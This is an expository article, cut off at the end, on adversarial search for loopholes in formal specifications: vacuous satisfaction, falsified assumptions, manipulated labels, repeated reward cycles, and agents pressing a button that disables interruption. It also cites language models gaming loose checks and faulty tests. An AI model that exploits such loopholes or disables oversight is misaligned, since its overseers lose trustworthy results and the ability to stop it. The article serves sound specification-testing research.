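# Adversarial search for behaviors that satisfy a formal specification but violate its intent

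## Satisfying a specification without doing what its author meant

A formal specification states what counts as success in a form that a machine can check. It may be a formula in temporal logic, a condition on a program's output, a suite of tests, a theorem to be proved or a reward function for a learning agent. The checker compares behavior only with the text of the specification, so behavior that the author never wanted can pass. Adversarial search looks for such behavior before anyone relies on the specification. An engineer has an optimizer, a solver or a language model satisfy a draft specification in any way it can, then examines the results.

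Suppose the designer of an office-cleaning robot requires that whenever the robot sees dirt, the floor must eventually be clean. If the robot covers its camera, it sees no dirt, so the requirement never applies and the checker reports success even if the floor is dirty. This example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any. Covering the camera is a loophole, which is a way of satisfying the specification that lies outside its author's intent. A gamer is any searcher, human or machine, that sets out to satisfy a specification without regard to that intent.

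### From accidents to a deliberate search

The idea grew out of a collection of accidents, most of them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It circled around hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Victoria Krakovna started a public list of such cases in 2018 with about 30 entries. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counted around 60 and defined the phenomenon as behavior that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one entry, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's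 bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

The designers in these cases learned of the loophole from a finished agent. A gaming search looks for such loopholes deliberately, while the specification is still a draft. The 2020 essay gives a reason to use a strong searcher. A very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a specification that looks sound under weak optimization can fail under stronger optimization. Models capable of gaming specifications are now easy to find. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a language model could score well by unintended means. In one, the file describing a task was empty, but a model could still pass a loose format check by inventing a summary of the missing article.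 All the frontier models tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks exploited the settings 32 to 170 percent more often than its predecessor.

### The robot as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model an agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function p that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

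A small version of the cleaning robot has four states, since the floor is dirty or clean and the lens is open or covered. The robot can scrub, cover the lens or wait. Suppose scrubbing cleans a dirty floor nine times in ten and covering the lens always works. An episode lasts two steps and starts with a dirty floor and an open lens.

A specification φ refers to these states only through propositions, here *dirt_seen* and *clean*, which a labeling function links to the states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this function as a map L: S × A × S → 2^P, which takes a state, an action and the resulting state and returns the set of propositions in P that are now true. For the robot, L returns *clean* if the floor is clean after the step, and *dirt_seen* if the floor is dirty and the lens is open. If the robot covers its lens above a dirty floor, L returns the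 empty set.

That label is correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) works from what it calls a perfect labeling function, whose labels must keep enough of the history to determine the reward and when the episode ends. The robot's labels meet that standard because φ depends only on *dirt_seen* and *clean*. But the robot's own actions determine whether *dirt_seen* is ever true, and the designer provided no proposition for unseen dirt.

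### Temporal logic on finite and infinite traces

A trace is the sequence of labels that a run produces. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces using the usual connectives (not, and, or, if-then) and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Holds at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G x (globally) | x holds then and at every later step | G ¬collision: the robot never hits anything |
| F x (finally) | x holds then or at some later step | F docked: the robot reaches its charger at some point |
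| X x (next) | x holds at the following step | X moving: the robot moves on the next step |
| x U y (until) | y holds then or later, and x holds at every step before that | ¬mopping U sign_out: no mopping before the warning sign is out |

The cleaning specification φ = G(dirt_seen → F clean) requires that whenever the robot sees dirt, the floor is clean then or later. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) lists this form among the standard ones under the name "response". The arrow is material implication, which is true whenever its left side is false, so a robot that never sees dirt satisfies φ. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

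Classical LTL applies to infinite traces, and a variant, LTLf, applies to finite ones. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, compares the two. On a finite trace, G covers only the steps up to the last, F must be satisfied by the last step, and X x is false at the last step because no next step exists. The choice of logic matters a good deal for φ. In the two-step episode, the trace {dirt_seen}, {clean} satisfies φ, while {dirt_seen}, {dirt_seen} violates it, because the end of the trace is a deadline. An infinite trace has no deadline, so if a robot sees dirt and puts off cleaning for a year, no recording of that year proves a violation, since the floor might still become clean afterwards.

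People who know these logics still get formulas wrong. When Greenman's team surveyed attendees of a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics, about 34 percent of the formulas respondents wrote from English descriptions were incorrect. Leaving out a G was among the more common errors across the whole study. Without its G, the robot's formula becomes dirt_seen → F clean, which requires cleaning only if dirt is seen at the first step. *Little Tricky Logic*, an earlier study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), points out that a verifier or planner applies a misunderstood formula without catching the mistake.

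Littman and colleagues use a small MDP to show why a designer might specify a task with a formula instead of a reward at each step. One action leads through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. The designer wants the highest probability of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, which always favors the second action. But with a discount of 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and p = 0.3, there is no penalty for bad states that would make a reward-maximizing agent choose the second action. The formula ¬bad U goal expresses the task directly, and the agent then maximizes the probability of satisfying it.

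Under that objective, the cleaning robot does better by covering its lens than by cleaning. A robot that scrubs at both steps fails twice with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so it satisfies φ with probability 0.99. A robot that covers its lens satisfies φ with probability 1. The optimizer selects the loophole only because it satisfies φ more reliably.

### Reward machines and program contracts

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that turns a task with several stages into rewards for a learner. It has a set of states U, a start state u₀, possibly some terminal states, one function that updates the state as labels arrive, and another that sets the reward. In the main example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the agent picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. Breaking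 a decoration on the way ends the episode with no reward. The reward for reaching the office is 1 or 0 depending on what happened before, so the agent has to learn over pairs of environment and machine states.

Many temporal-logic formulas can be translated into such machines automatically. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing tool to convert a formula into a finite-state machine, then attaches a reward of 1 to the transitions that complete the task and 0 to the rest. A machine for φ on finite traces needs two working states, "no cleaning pending" and "cleaning pending". The label *dirt_seen* moves it from the first to the second, and *clean* moves it back. It gives a reward of 1 if no cleaning is pending when the episode ends. If the lens is covered, the machine never leaves its start state, so it gives the full reward.

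Program contracts are specifications for software. A precondition states what must be true when a function starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it returns. Suppose a sorting function's precondition is that its input is a list of integers, and its postcondition is that its output is in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this contract, because the contract's author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Similarly, a program that stores the expected answers passes a test suite without computing anything. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), Lahiri places tests, executable specifications and formal specifications on one spectrum of ways to represent intent.

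### Too weak, too strong

Sat(φ) is the set of behaviors that satisfy the specification φ. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier et al., 2026) defines the corresponding sets for finite and infinite traces. The intent, I, is the set of behaviors that the specification's author would accept. Loopholes are the behaviors in Sat(φ) \ I, which satisfy the specification but which its author would not accept. A specification is too weak if it has any loopholes, and too strong if it rejects any behavior the author would accept, meaning that I \ Sat(φ) is not empty.

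The search is needed because nobody has a full list of the behaviors in I. Intent concerns the whole behavior, but φ depends only on its trace, so two behaviors with the same trace get the same verdict. If *dirt_seen* were the robot's only proposition, a spotless floor and a covered lens would both produce a trace of empty labels, and no formula over that vocabulary could distinguish them.

A specification can be both too strong and too weak. Some of the programming tasks that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set included a unit test with a wrong expected output. Such a test suite is too strong because it rejects correct programs, and too weak because it accepts a program that handles the faulty test as a special case.

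A gaming search detects only weakness in a specification, because it looks for members of Sat(φ), and a good behavior that φ wrongly excludes is not among them. If the robot's designer had required a clean floor within one second of seeing dirt, every physically possible cleaner would fail, but the search would still return behaviors such as covering the camera, with no sign that the deadline was impossible to meet. Finding excess strength requires starting from intended behaviors, for example by running known good solutions through the checker. *SpecGuard* addresses an extreme case in coding tasks, where no implementation could satisfy both the task's intent and the test requirements. It represents the two independently, checks for such a conflict before any agent runs, and produces a machine-checkable certificate when it finds one.

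Reward functions score behavior by degree, so they need a graded counterpart to the loophole. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, defines two reward functions as hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that the first function ranks π′ above π while the second ranks π above π′. In its example, the owner of a three-room house values each clean room at 1. A robot rewarded only for the attic scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no reversal occurs.

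We can apply this definition to φ by giving each behavior a 1 or a 0 for satisfying φ and another for matching the intent. A reversal between two individual behaviors then requires a wanted one that φ rejects and an unwanted one that φ admits. A specification that is merely too weak rejects no wanted behavior, so the honest cleaner and the robot with the covered lens tie at 1 on φ. A reversal can still occur between policies whose outcomes depend on chance. The scrubbing policy has an expected score of 0.99 on both counts, while the covering policy scores 1 on φ and 0 on intent. A weak specification can therefore favor the unwanted policy even though honest behavior also satisfies it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they are equivalent or one of them is constant.

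### How this differs from falsification

Engineers have long run automated searches against formal specifications, mostly to find violations. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as finding a disturbance that makes the system's run violate the specification. The system stays fixed, and the adversary controls things around it, such as inputs and other traffic. In a gaming search, the adversary controls the behavior being evaluated and must keep the specification φ true.

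In an example from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), the specification limits a simulated car's speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds. Full throttle throughout brings the car to 120.2 at the twentieth second, which is a counterexample. If the driver releases the throttle partway, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and passes 120 shortly afterward. This second run is a near miss and of no further use for falsification, but it is the more interesting one for someone who doubts the specification, because it is a loophole if the specification's author meant 120 as a limit for the whole drive.

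The falsifier also has an advantage over a gamer because it can measure how close a run is to violating the formula. Signal temporal logic, the variant of temporal logic in that study, assigns each run a robustness value, here 120 minus the peak speed in the window. The value is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, so the falsifier can search by minimizing it. No such value exists for distance from an intent that nobody has written out. A gamer can optimize satisfaction of φ, but someone or something else must decide whether the result was wanted.

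### The search as a loop

In practice the search is a cycle that begins with drafts of the labeling function, the environment model and φ. The gamer uses these to find a behavior that satisfies φ, here a robot that covers its lens and then waits. The engineer replays the behavior, ideally in a second simulator or on the real machine, and checks φ again. This filters out results that depend entirely on a bug in the first simulator. For example, Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a real robot might not be able to do.

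The behaviors that survive go to the intent oracle, which decides whether each one is wanted. The oracle can be a person watching the replay, a reference solution, a second specification or a language model acting as judge. Some cases, such as the covered lens, are easy to judge, but surprise alone is a poor criterion. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block to move 37, the unexpected move by AlphaGo that startled Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol, and they concede that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of novelty.

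The author then repairs the specification, perhaps by changing φ or by giving the labeling function a better source of information about dirt. The author also checks that the behaviors the oracle has already approved still pass, since a hasty repair can make φ too strong. The gamer then starts again on the new draft. If the repair only forbids a covered lens, the gamer may next find another trick that Amodei and colleagues foresaw, in which the robot leaves its camera alone and lays something opaque over the mess.

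## Recurring loopholes in temporal-logic and reward-machine objectives

Loopholes in formal objectives tend to come from a few mistakes in writing them, so engineers have a fair idea of where to look first in a new draft. The table lists six kinds, which can overlap. For example, the robot with the covered lens keeps its cleaning rule from triggering by interfering with what a label measures.

| Loophole | Example objective | Unwanted behavior | Authoring slip |
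|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a trigger | G(dirt_seen → F clean) | The robot covers its lens and never sees dirt | Taking for granted that the trigger will occur whenever it matters |
| Making an assumption false | assumptions → guarantees | A server never grants anything, so its clients cannot behave as assumed | Putting something the system can influence on the left of the arrow |
| Manipulating what labels measure | F(gold ∧ F depot) | A mining robot digs one cell repeatedly until its estimate of having gold is high | Naming a fact while measuring only evidence for it |
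| Postponing, or using the end of the trace | F clean; G F docked | The robot puts off cleaning, or docks only at the last step | Setting no deadline, or moving a formula from infinite to finite traces |
| Repeating a rewarded cycle | A reward machine that pays 1 per item binned and 5 for finishing | The robot bins the same item forever | Paying for an event that the agent can undo and repeat |
| Harming something φ never mentions | F goal | The robot disables its off switch on the way | Leaving out a condition that seemed too obvious to write |

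### Avoiding the trigger

Hardware engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction long before anyone trained a reinforcement learner on rules such as G(dirt_seen → F clean). Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* cites Beer and colleagues, who found that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

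Ball and Kupferman test for vacuity by replacing one occurrence of a subformula at a time. They replace the occurrence with *false* if it is under an even number of negations (positive polarity), and with *true* if it is under an odd number (negative polarity). Either replacement makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the system still satisfies the new formula, the occurrence did not affect whether the system satisfied the original, and the satisfaction is vacuous.

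The cleaning rule can also be written as G(¬dirt_seen ∨ F clean), where *dirt_seen* has negative polarity and *clean* has positive polarity. Replacing *clean* with *false* gives G ¬dirt_seen, which the robot with the covered lens also satisfies. Replacing *dirt_seen* with *true* gives G F clean, which it doesn't satisfy. The robot satisfies the original rule vacuously if it still satisfies the formula after even one such replacement.

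Some formulas are vacuous in every system that satisfies them. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues) gives the example G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant), which is equivalent to G F grant, although whoever wrote it presumably believed that *busy* made a difference. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) reports that such vacuities are common in benchmark specifications written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL built from assumptions and guarantees. Checking for inherent vacuity requires only the formula, so an author can do it before any search. But the check won't find the covered lens, because every part of the cleaning rule matters for robots that see dirt and then clean it.

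### Making an environment assumption false

In reactive synthesis, a program constructs a system automatically from a formula. The formula usually has the form assumptions → guarantees, since few systems can keep their promises in every possible environment. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, show what can go wrong with a small request-and-grant protocol:

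(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The environment controls the request r, and the system controls the grant g. The formula ¬r W g, where W means "weak until", holds if no request comes before the next grant, or if neither ever comes. So the environment is supposed to make infinitely many requests, but never to repeat a request before a grant. In return, the system should grant each request at the next step.

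Now suppose the system never grants anything.

1. The environment makes a request at some step t. The system gives no grant at step t + 1, which violates the guarantee.
2. The environment may not make another request until a grant arrives, and none ever will.
3. If the environment respects that rule, the request at t is its last. It then fails to make infinitely many requests, so an assumption is false.
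4. If the environment makes another request anyway, it breaks the rule against repeating requests, so an assumption is again false.
5. If the environment never makes a request at all, the assumption of infinitely many requests is false from the start.

The left side of the implication is false in every case, so the system satisfies the specification. This satisfaction is also vacuous by the replacement test, because replacing the guarantee with *false* leaves a formula that requires only that some assumption fail, and the system ensures that one does.

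Bloem and colleagues compare this system to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one. An implication fails only when its assumptions hold and its guarantee doesn't. A system that can influence the assumptions can therefore satisfy the implication by breaking them, which may be easier than meeting the guarantee.

Synthesis tools for GR(1) use a stricter form of the implication. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, where a safety property is one whose violation occurs at a definite step. This rules out the strategy above, because the system breaks G(r → X g) at step t + 1, before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But relaxing the guarantee to G(r → F g) makes the strategy work again, because a grant that must arrive "eventually" is never overdue at any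 particular step.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. In one example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells. The robot must keep visiting two of the corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The tool slugs returned a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move to the upper part of the maze, then stays forever in the lower corner that the obstacle needs to visit.

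The designer wanted the robot always to leave the obstacle some way of meeting the assumptions made about it. No extra clause in linear temporal logic can express this condition, because it depends on what remains possible at each point, and two systems can produce the same run even though only one of them meets it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore build the condition into the synthesis algorithm.

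### Manipulating what the labels measure

An agent can also satisfy a formula by changing the labels without changing the world. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which is exploiting a badly specified reward function, from reward tampering, which is interfering with the process that computes the reward, including the observations it uses. A robot that covers a camera lens is partly gaming and partly tampering, because it interferes with an observation but every label is still correct.

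The loophole takes another form when a proposition names a fact that the labeling function can only estimate. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* notes that traditional methods for using reward machines assume perfect labels. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its tasks, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. Suppose it gives a cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. One method of tracking progress treats each dig as independent evidence, so after k digs in that cell the estimated probability of having gold is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability remains 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. Agents trained with this method dug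 repeatedly in the same cell.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the arithmetic for the same error in a kitchen-cleaning task. Each chore has a one-third chance of already being done, and the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. If it waits outside for t steps, its estimated probability that the dishes are done rises to 1 − (2/3)^t, or 0.98 after ten steps. In the later experiments, agents often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen. In a driving task, the agent had only a forward-facing camera. A version that treated the most likely label as certain often reversed through a red light, because it couldn't see the color while driving backward.

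In the 2024 experiments, the training reward came from the true labels, so these agents were mostly acting on mistaken beliefs rather than collecting unearned reward. If a designer based the reward on the estimates instead, digging in one cell or waiting in the foyer would become a good way to earn it. A verifier that accepts a task as complete once a classifier is 95 percent confident has the same weakness whenever the agent can query the classifier repeatedly and the classifier's errors are correlated.

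People exploit measurements in much the same way. The institutional examples in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) include schools that discharge low-scoring students when their funding depends on graduation rates.

### Postponement and the end of the trace

F clean has no deadline on an infinite trace, so whether a learner gains anything by finishing sooner depends on how the designer turns the formula into rewards. One common method, eventual discounting, reduces the reward with each visit to an accepting state of the automaton that tracks the formula, and ignores the steps between visits. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) points out that this gives the same return to every policy that eventually satisfies F a, however long it takes. A robot that cleans today therefore earns the same return as one that cleans next year. If waiting saves even a little battery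 power and the designer penalizes power use, the slower robot earns more.

Designers accept this because ordinary discounting can favor frequent rewards over a higher chance of satisfying the formula. Jackermeier and Abate give an example with two actions. The safe action always leads to a cycle that passes an accepting state every second step. The risky action leads with probability 0.99 to a cycle that is accepting at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. At a discount of 0.9, the safe action has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and the risky one has a value of 0.99/(1 − 0.9) = 9.9, so the learner chooses the risky action despite its 1 percent chance of violating the formula. Jackermeier and Abate still discount every step in their own method because they want policies that finish quickly.

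Another approach puts the discount into the logic. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives F and G their own discount factors, so late satisfaction counts for less. Under the discounted version of F G p, an unbroken stretch of m steps of p that starts after n steps has value λ₁^n(1 − λ₂^m). This penalizes delay but opens a smaller loophole. With λ₂ = 0.9, a robot told to dock and stay docked gets 88 percent of the maximum value if it docks at once and leaves after 20 steps.

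*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that learning infinite-horizon objectives is intractable in general, because a small error about the environment can change the probability of satisfaction by an arbitrary amount. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) notes that, in practice, a policy produces only finite trajectories. If the designer evaluates an infinite-horizon formula with finite-trace rules, its meaning can change. On an infinite trace, G F docked requires the robot to keep returning to its charger. On a finite trace, it requires only that the robot be docked at the last step, because that also satisfies F docked at every earlier step. A robot meant to return regularly can therefore satisfy the formula by staying away all day and docking just before the episode ends.

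The last step can also give an agent a reason to avoid a trigger. Under G(dirt_seen → X clean), seeing dirt at the last step violates the formula, because X clean is false when there is no next step. A robot that cleans as intended until the last step and then covers its lens is more likely to satisfy the formula than one that leaves its lens uncovered.

### Repeating a rewarded cycle

Reward machines can contain loops, which is useful for repeated tasks such as deliveries. A loop creates a loophole when the agent can undo the event that earned the reward and then earn it again.

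Suppose a trash-collecting robot's reward machine has two nonterminal states, "hands empty" and "holding trash". Picking up a piece of trash gives no reward and moves the machine to "holding trash". Dropping the piece into the office bin gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine back to "hands empty". Taking it to the dumpster outside instead gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The designer expects the robot to bin every piece it finds except the last, which it should carry outside. Each action takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

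Consider the robot when it is holding the last piece. If it goes to the dumpster, it gets 5 at once. If it drops the piece into the bin, it gets 1, and it can take the piece out at the next step and drop it in again at the one after. A reward of 1 every two steps is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The robot therefore prefers the bin. Two steps later it faces the same choice with the same values, so it never finishes.

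In general, a reward of c every k steps is worth c/(1 − γ^k), and the reward for finishing must exceed this. The threshold rises steeply as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Raising the final reward to 6 stops the robot from looping when γ is 0.9, but at 0.99 the loop is worth 50.25 and the robot goes back to the bin.

The boat that circled, hitting the same blocks, had found a cycle of this type. Amodei and colleagues foresaw another, in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes makes more of them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* describes how institutions can similarly create problems in order to solve them, as when a poverty program measured by head count produces repeated cycles of relief and relapse.

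An agent that lingers where it earns rewards may have failed to discover the intended behavior rather than found a loophole. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to region A and then to region B. The reward machine gave a reward of 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed near A and collected about 800 per episode, while those that went on to B collected about 3,000. The intended behavior earned more, but the agents near A had not discovered it. When the researchers added a rule that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side too long, all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

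*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests a test to separate these cases. The engineer takes a run that contains the unwanted behavior, changes it as little as possible to remove that behavior, and compares the two returns. If the unwanted version earns more, the reward function probably has a loophole. The trash robot's cycle earns 5.26, compared with 5 for the edited run, so its reward machine needs repair. The cart near A earns 800, compared with 3,000 for the edited run, which suggests a problem with the training.

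### Harming something φ never mentions

The formula F goal is true of any run that reaches the goal, whatever the agent does on the way. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) reports a test of this in Safe Interruptibility, one of a published set of safety environments. In it, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward, which favors pressing the button, pressed it in 47 of 50 training runs. When Bacchiani instead rewarded agents for satisfying F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed, they did not press it in any of the 50 runs, and they satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest value the environment allows.

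That repair was possible because the vocabulary already had a proposition for the button. Otherwise the author would have had to add one first.

The replacement test for vacuity doesn't help here, because it changes parts of a formula and can't change a part that is missing. Ball and Kupferman describe a complementary check, called coverage, that changes the system instead. If the formula remains true after a variable is altered in some state of the system, the formula doesn't cover that variable in that state. They explain that such gaps last because the designer often writes the specification too, so a behavior missing from it has probably escaped the designer's attention.

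### How often learners leave a clause idle

A learned policy produces different runs, and a clause may matter in some of them and not in others. Bacchiani therefore defines a conditional vacuity score. For a policy π, a formula φ and an occurrence ψ of one of its subformulas,

V_ψ(π) = 1 − Pr(the run violates the strengthened φ | the run satisfies φ),

where the strengthened φ has ψ replaced by *true* or *false*, whichever makes it harder to satisfy. A score of 1 means that ψ never mattered in a successful run, and 0 means that it always did. If the policy never satisfies φ, the score is undefined.

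The main experiment uses FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added two labeled squares and the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The specification φ requires an agent that enters the *act* square to visit *reset* later. Two eight-step paths reach the goal safely, one through both squares and the other avoiding *act*. Both satisfy φ and earn the same task return, but the path that avoids *act* never triggers the reset requirement.

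Bacchiani trained agents under three reward schemes, with 50 random seeds for each. The task-only scheme did not depend on φ. The sparse scheme gave a reward at the end of each episode that satisfied φ. The shaped scheme added intermediate rewards for progress toward satisfying φ. To compare the schemes, Bacchiani took each policy's vacuity score and subtracted the average score of other policies with similar satisfaction and task return.

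| Reward scheme | Mean excess vacuity of the reset clause | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task-only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Under the sparse scheme, 44 of the 50 seeds had positive excess, even though a policy with a vacuity score of zero could do equally well. Bacchiani proves that the sparse and shaped schemes have the same set of optimal policies. The learner's route to an optimum affected which one it found, so a gaming search that uses a single reward scheme may keep returning the same kind of solution. These results come from one small environment, although Bacchiani also reran the experiment with different reward sizes and learning settings, and with a second learning algorithm.

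In Taxi, an agent picks up and drops off a passenger, and must revisit a maintenance location if it ever gets a maintenance warning. Every trained agent avoided the warning, so the maintenance clause was vacuous under all three schemes, though Bacchiani used only five seeds per scheme. A variant of OfficeWorld, in which the agent must avoid decorations, gave a similar result because the map has a route around them that is just as good. In a simulated water tank, by contrast, agents trained on the formula satisfied it almost every time, and the two clauses about switching the tank's valve mattered in every successful run.

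In two larger grid tasks, one that requires visiting colored squares in order while dealing with bombs and one with a moving enemy, some learners never satisfied φ. With task-only or sparse rewards, none of 28 seeds found a satisfying policy in the bomb task and none of 11 did in the enemy task, even in checks that ran to a million episodes for task-only rewards and two million for sparse ones. With shaped rewards, every seed succeeded. The vacuity score was undefined for the failures. If those learners had been searching for loopholes, their failure to find any would have reflected the difficulty of learning and given no evidence about the specification.

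Two of the safety environments gave milder versions of the same result. In one, agents had to avoid punishment even when their supervisor was absent. Task-only and sparse training reached a satisfaction probability of 0.5 in every seed, while shaped training reached 1. In the other, drinking whisky made the agent's later actions unreliable. Task-only training found a fully satisfying policy in 27 of 50 seeds and recovered with more training.

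Bacchiani also asked whether weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can show if the clause influenced training. Often it can't, because if some policy satisfies the original formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weakened one with certainty and is optimal for both. The trained agents may then differ only because they found different optima.

To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani screened 4,526 subformula occurrences in 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. In 3,482 cases, the proposed change collided with the change to another occurrence, and in 1,297, the occurrence was indispensable to the whole formula. These categories overlap, and only 631 occurrences passed the syntactic screen. These are counts of places where a weakening experiment would be hard to interpret, not an estimate of how many published specifications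 have loopholes.

A better experiment did detect an influence. Bacchiani trained one group of FrozenLake agents to visit the *act* square and another to avoid it. Both groups could earn the same task return. The agents learned their group's objective in all 50 seeds per group, and the two groups visited clearly different squares.

### When vacuity signals a loophole

Vacuous satisfaction is often harmless, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose the robot leaves its lens uncovered and scrubs at both steps. With probability 0.9, the first scrub works and the floor is clean before the labeling function can record any dirt, so *dirt_seen* is never true. The clause matters only if the first scrub fails and the second succeeds, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The robot satisfies φ with probability 0.99, so its vacuity score is 1 − 0.09/0.99, or about 0.91. The robot with the covered lens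 scores 1, so a high score does not distinguish it from the robot that cleans as intended.

Vacuous satisfaction is harmless for a different reason in another variant of OfficeWorld, where the agent may collect coffee and mail in either order and the formula has a branch for each order. All 300 trained policies succeeded, and each branch was vacuous in roughly half of them because the agent had used the other. Even the FrozenLake result does not prove gaming. If *act* stands for switching on a machine that someone must later reset, an agent that never switches it on has done nothing wrong.

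Ball and Kupferman distinguish strong vacuity, in which part of the specification has no effect on anything the system can do, from weak vacuity, in which it has no effect on the tests that were run. Strong vacuity means that some behavior the specification's author expected cannot happen, while weak vacuity may mean only that there were too few tests. A trained agent makes the two harder to tell apart, because it chooses which situations it enters and so in effect selects its own tests.

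A more telling check is whether the condition behind the trigger persists while the trigger is false. The trigger *dirt_seen* is false both after a robot has scrubbed the floor clean and when the lens is covered, but in the second case the floor is still dirty. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside φ, such as a second camera or the simulator's record of the floor.

An engineer can also force the triggering condition to occur, which Bacchiani recommends for policies with high vacuity because their behavior when the clause applies hasn't been observed. If the engineer fixes the lens open and starts both robots above a dirty floor, the one that follows the specification's intent scrubs. The other may clean well once it can't close the lens, or it may never have learned how.

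A policy with a low vacuity score can still violate the specification's intent. For example, a robot that sees dirt, waits a year and then cleans it satisfies the infinite-trace version of φ with a vacuity score of 0 for *clean*.

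## Searching with solvers, mutation and fuzzing

An engineer can use a tool that builds systems from formulas to game a specification without modifying the tool, because the formula is its only input. Other formal tools need some setup. An engineer can use them to test a contract on chosen examples, or to slightly change a program or its specification and check whether the old proof still passes.

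### Synthesizers and the degenerate arbiter

Consider an arbiter that shares one resource between two processes. Process 1 requests the resource with the signal r₁ and the arbiter grants it with g₁, while process 2 has r₂ and g₂. A natural specification is

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂)

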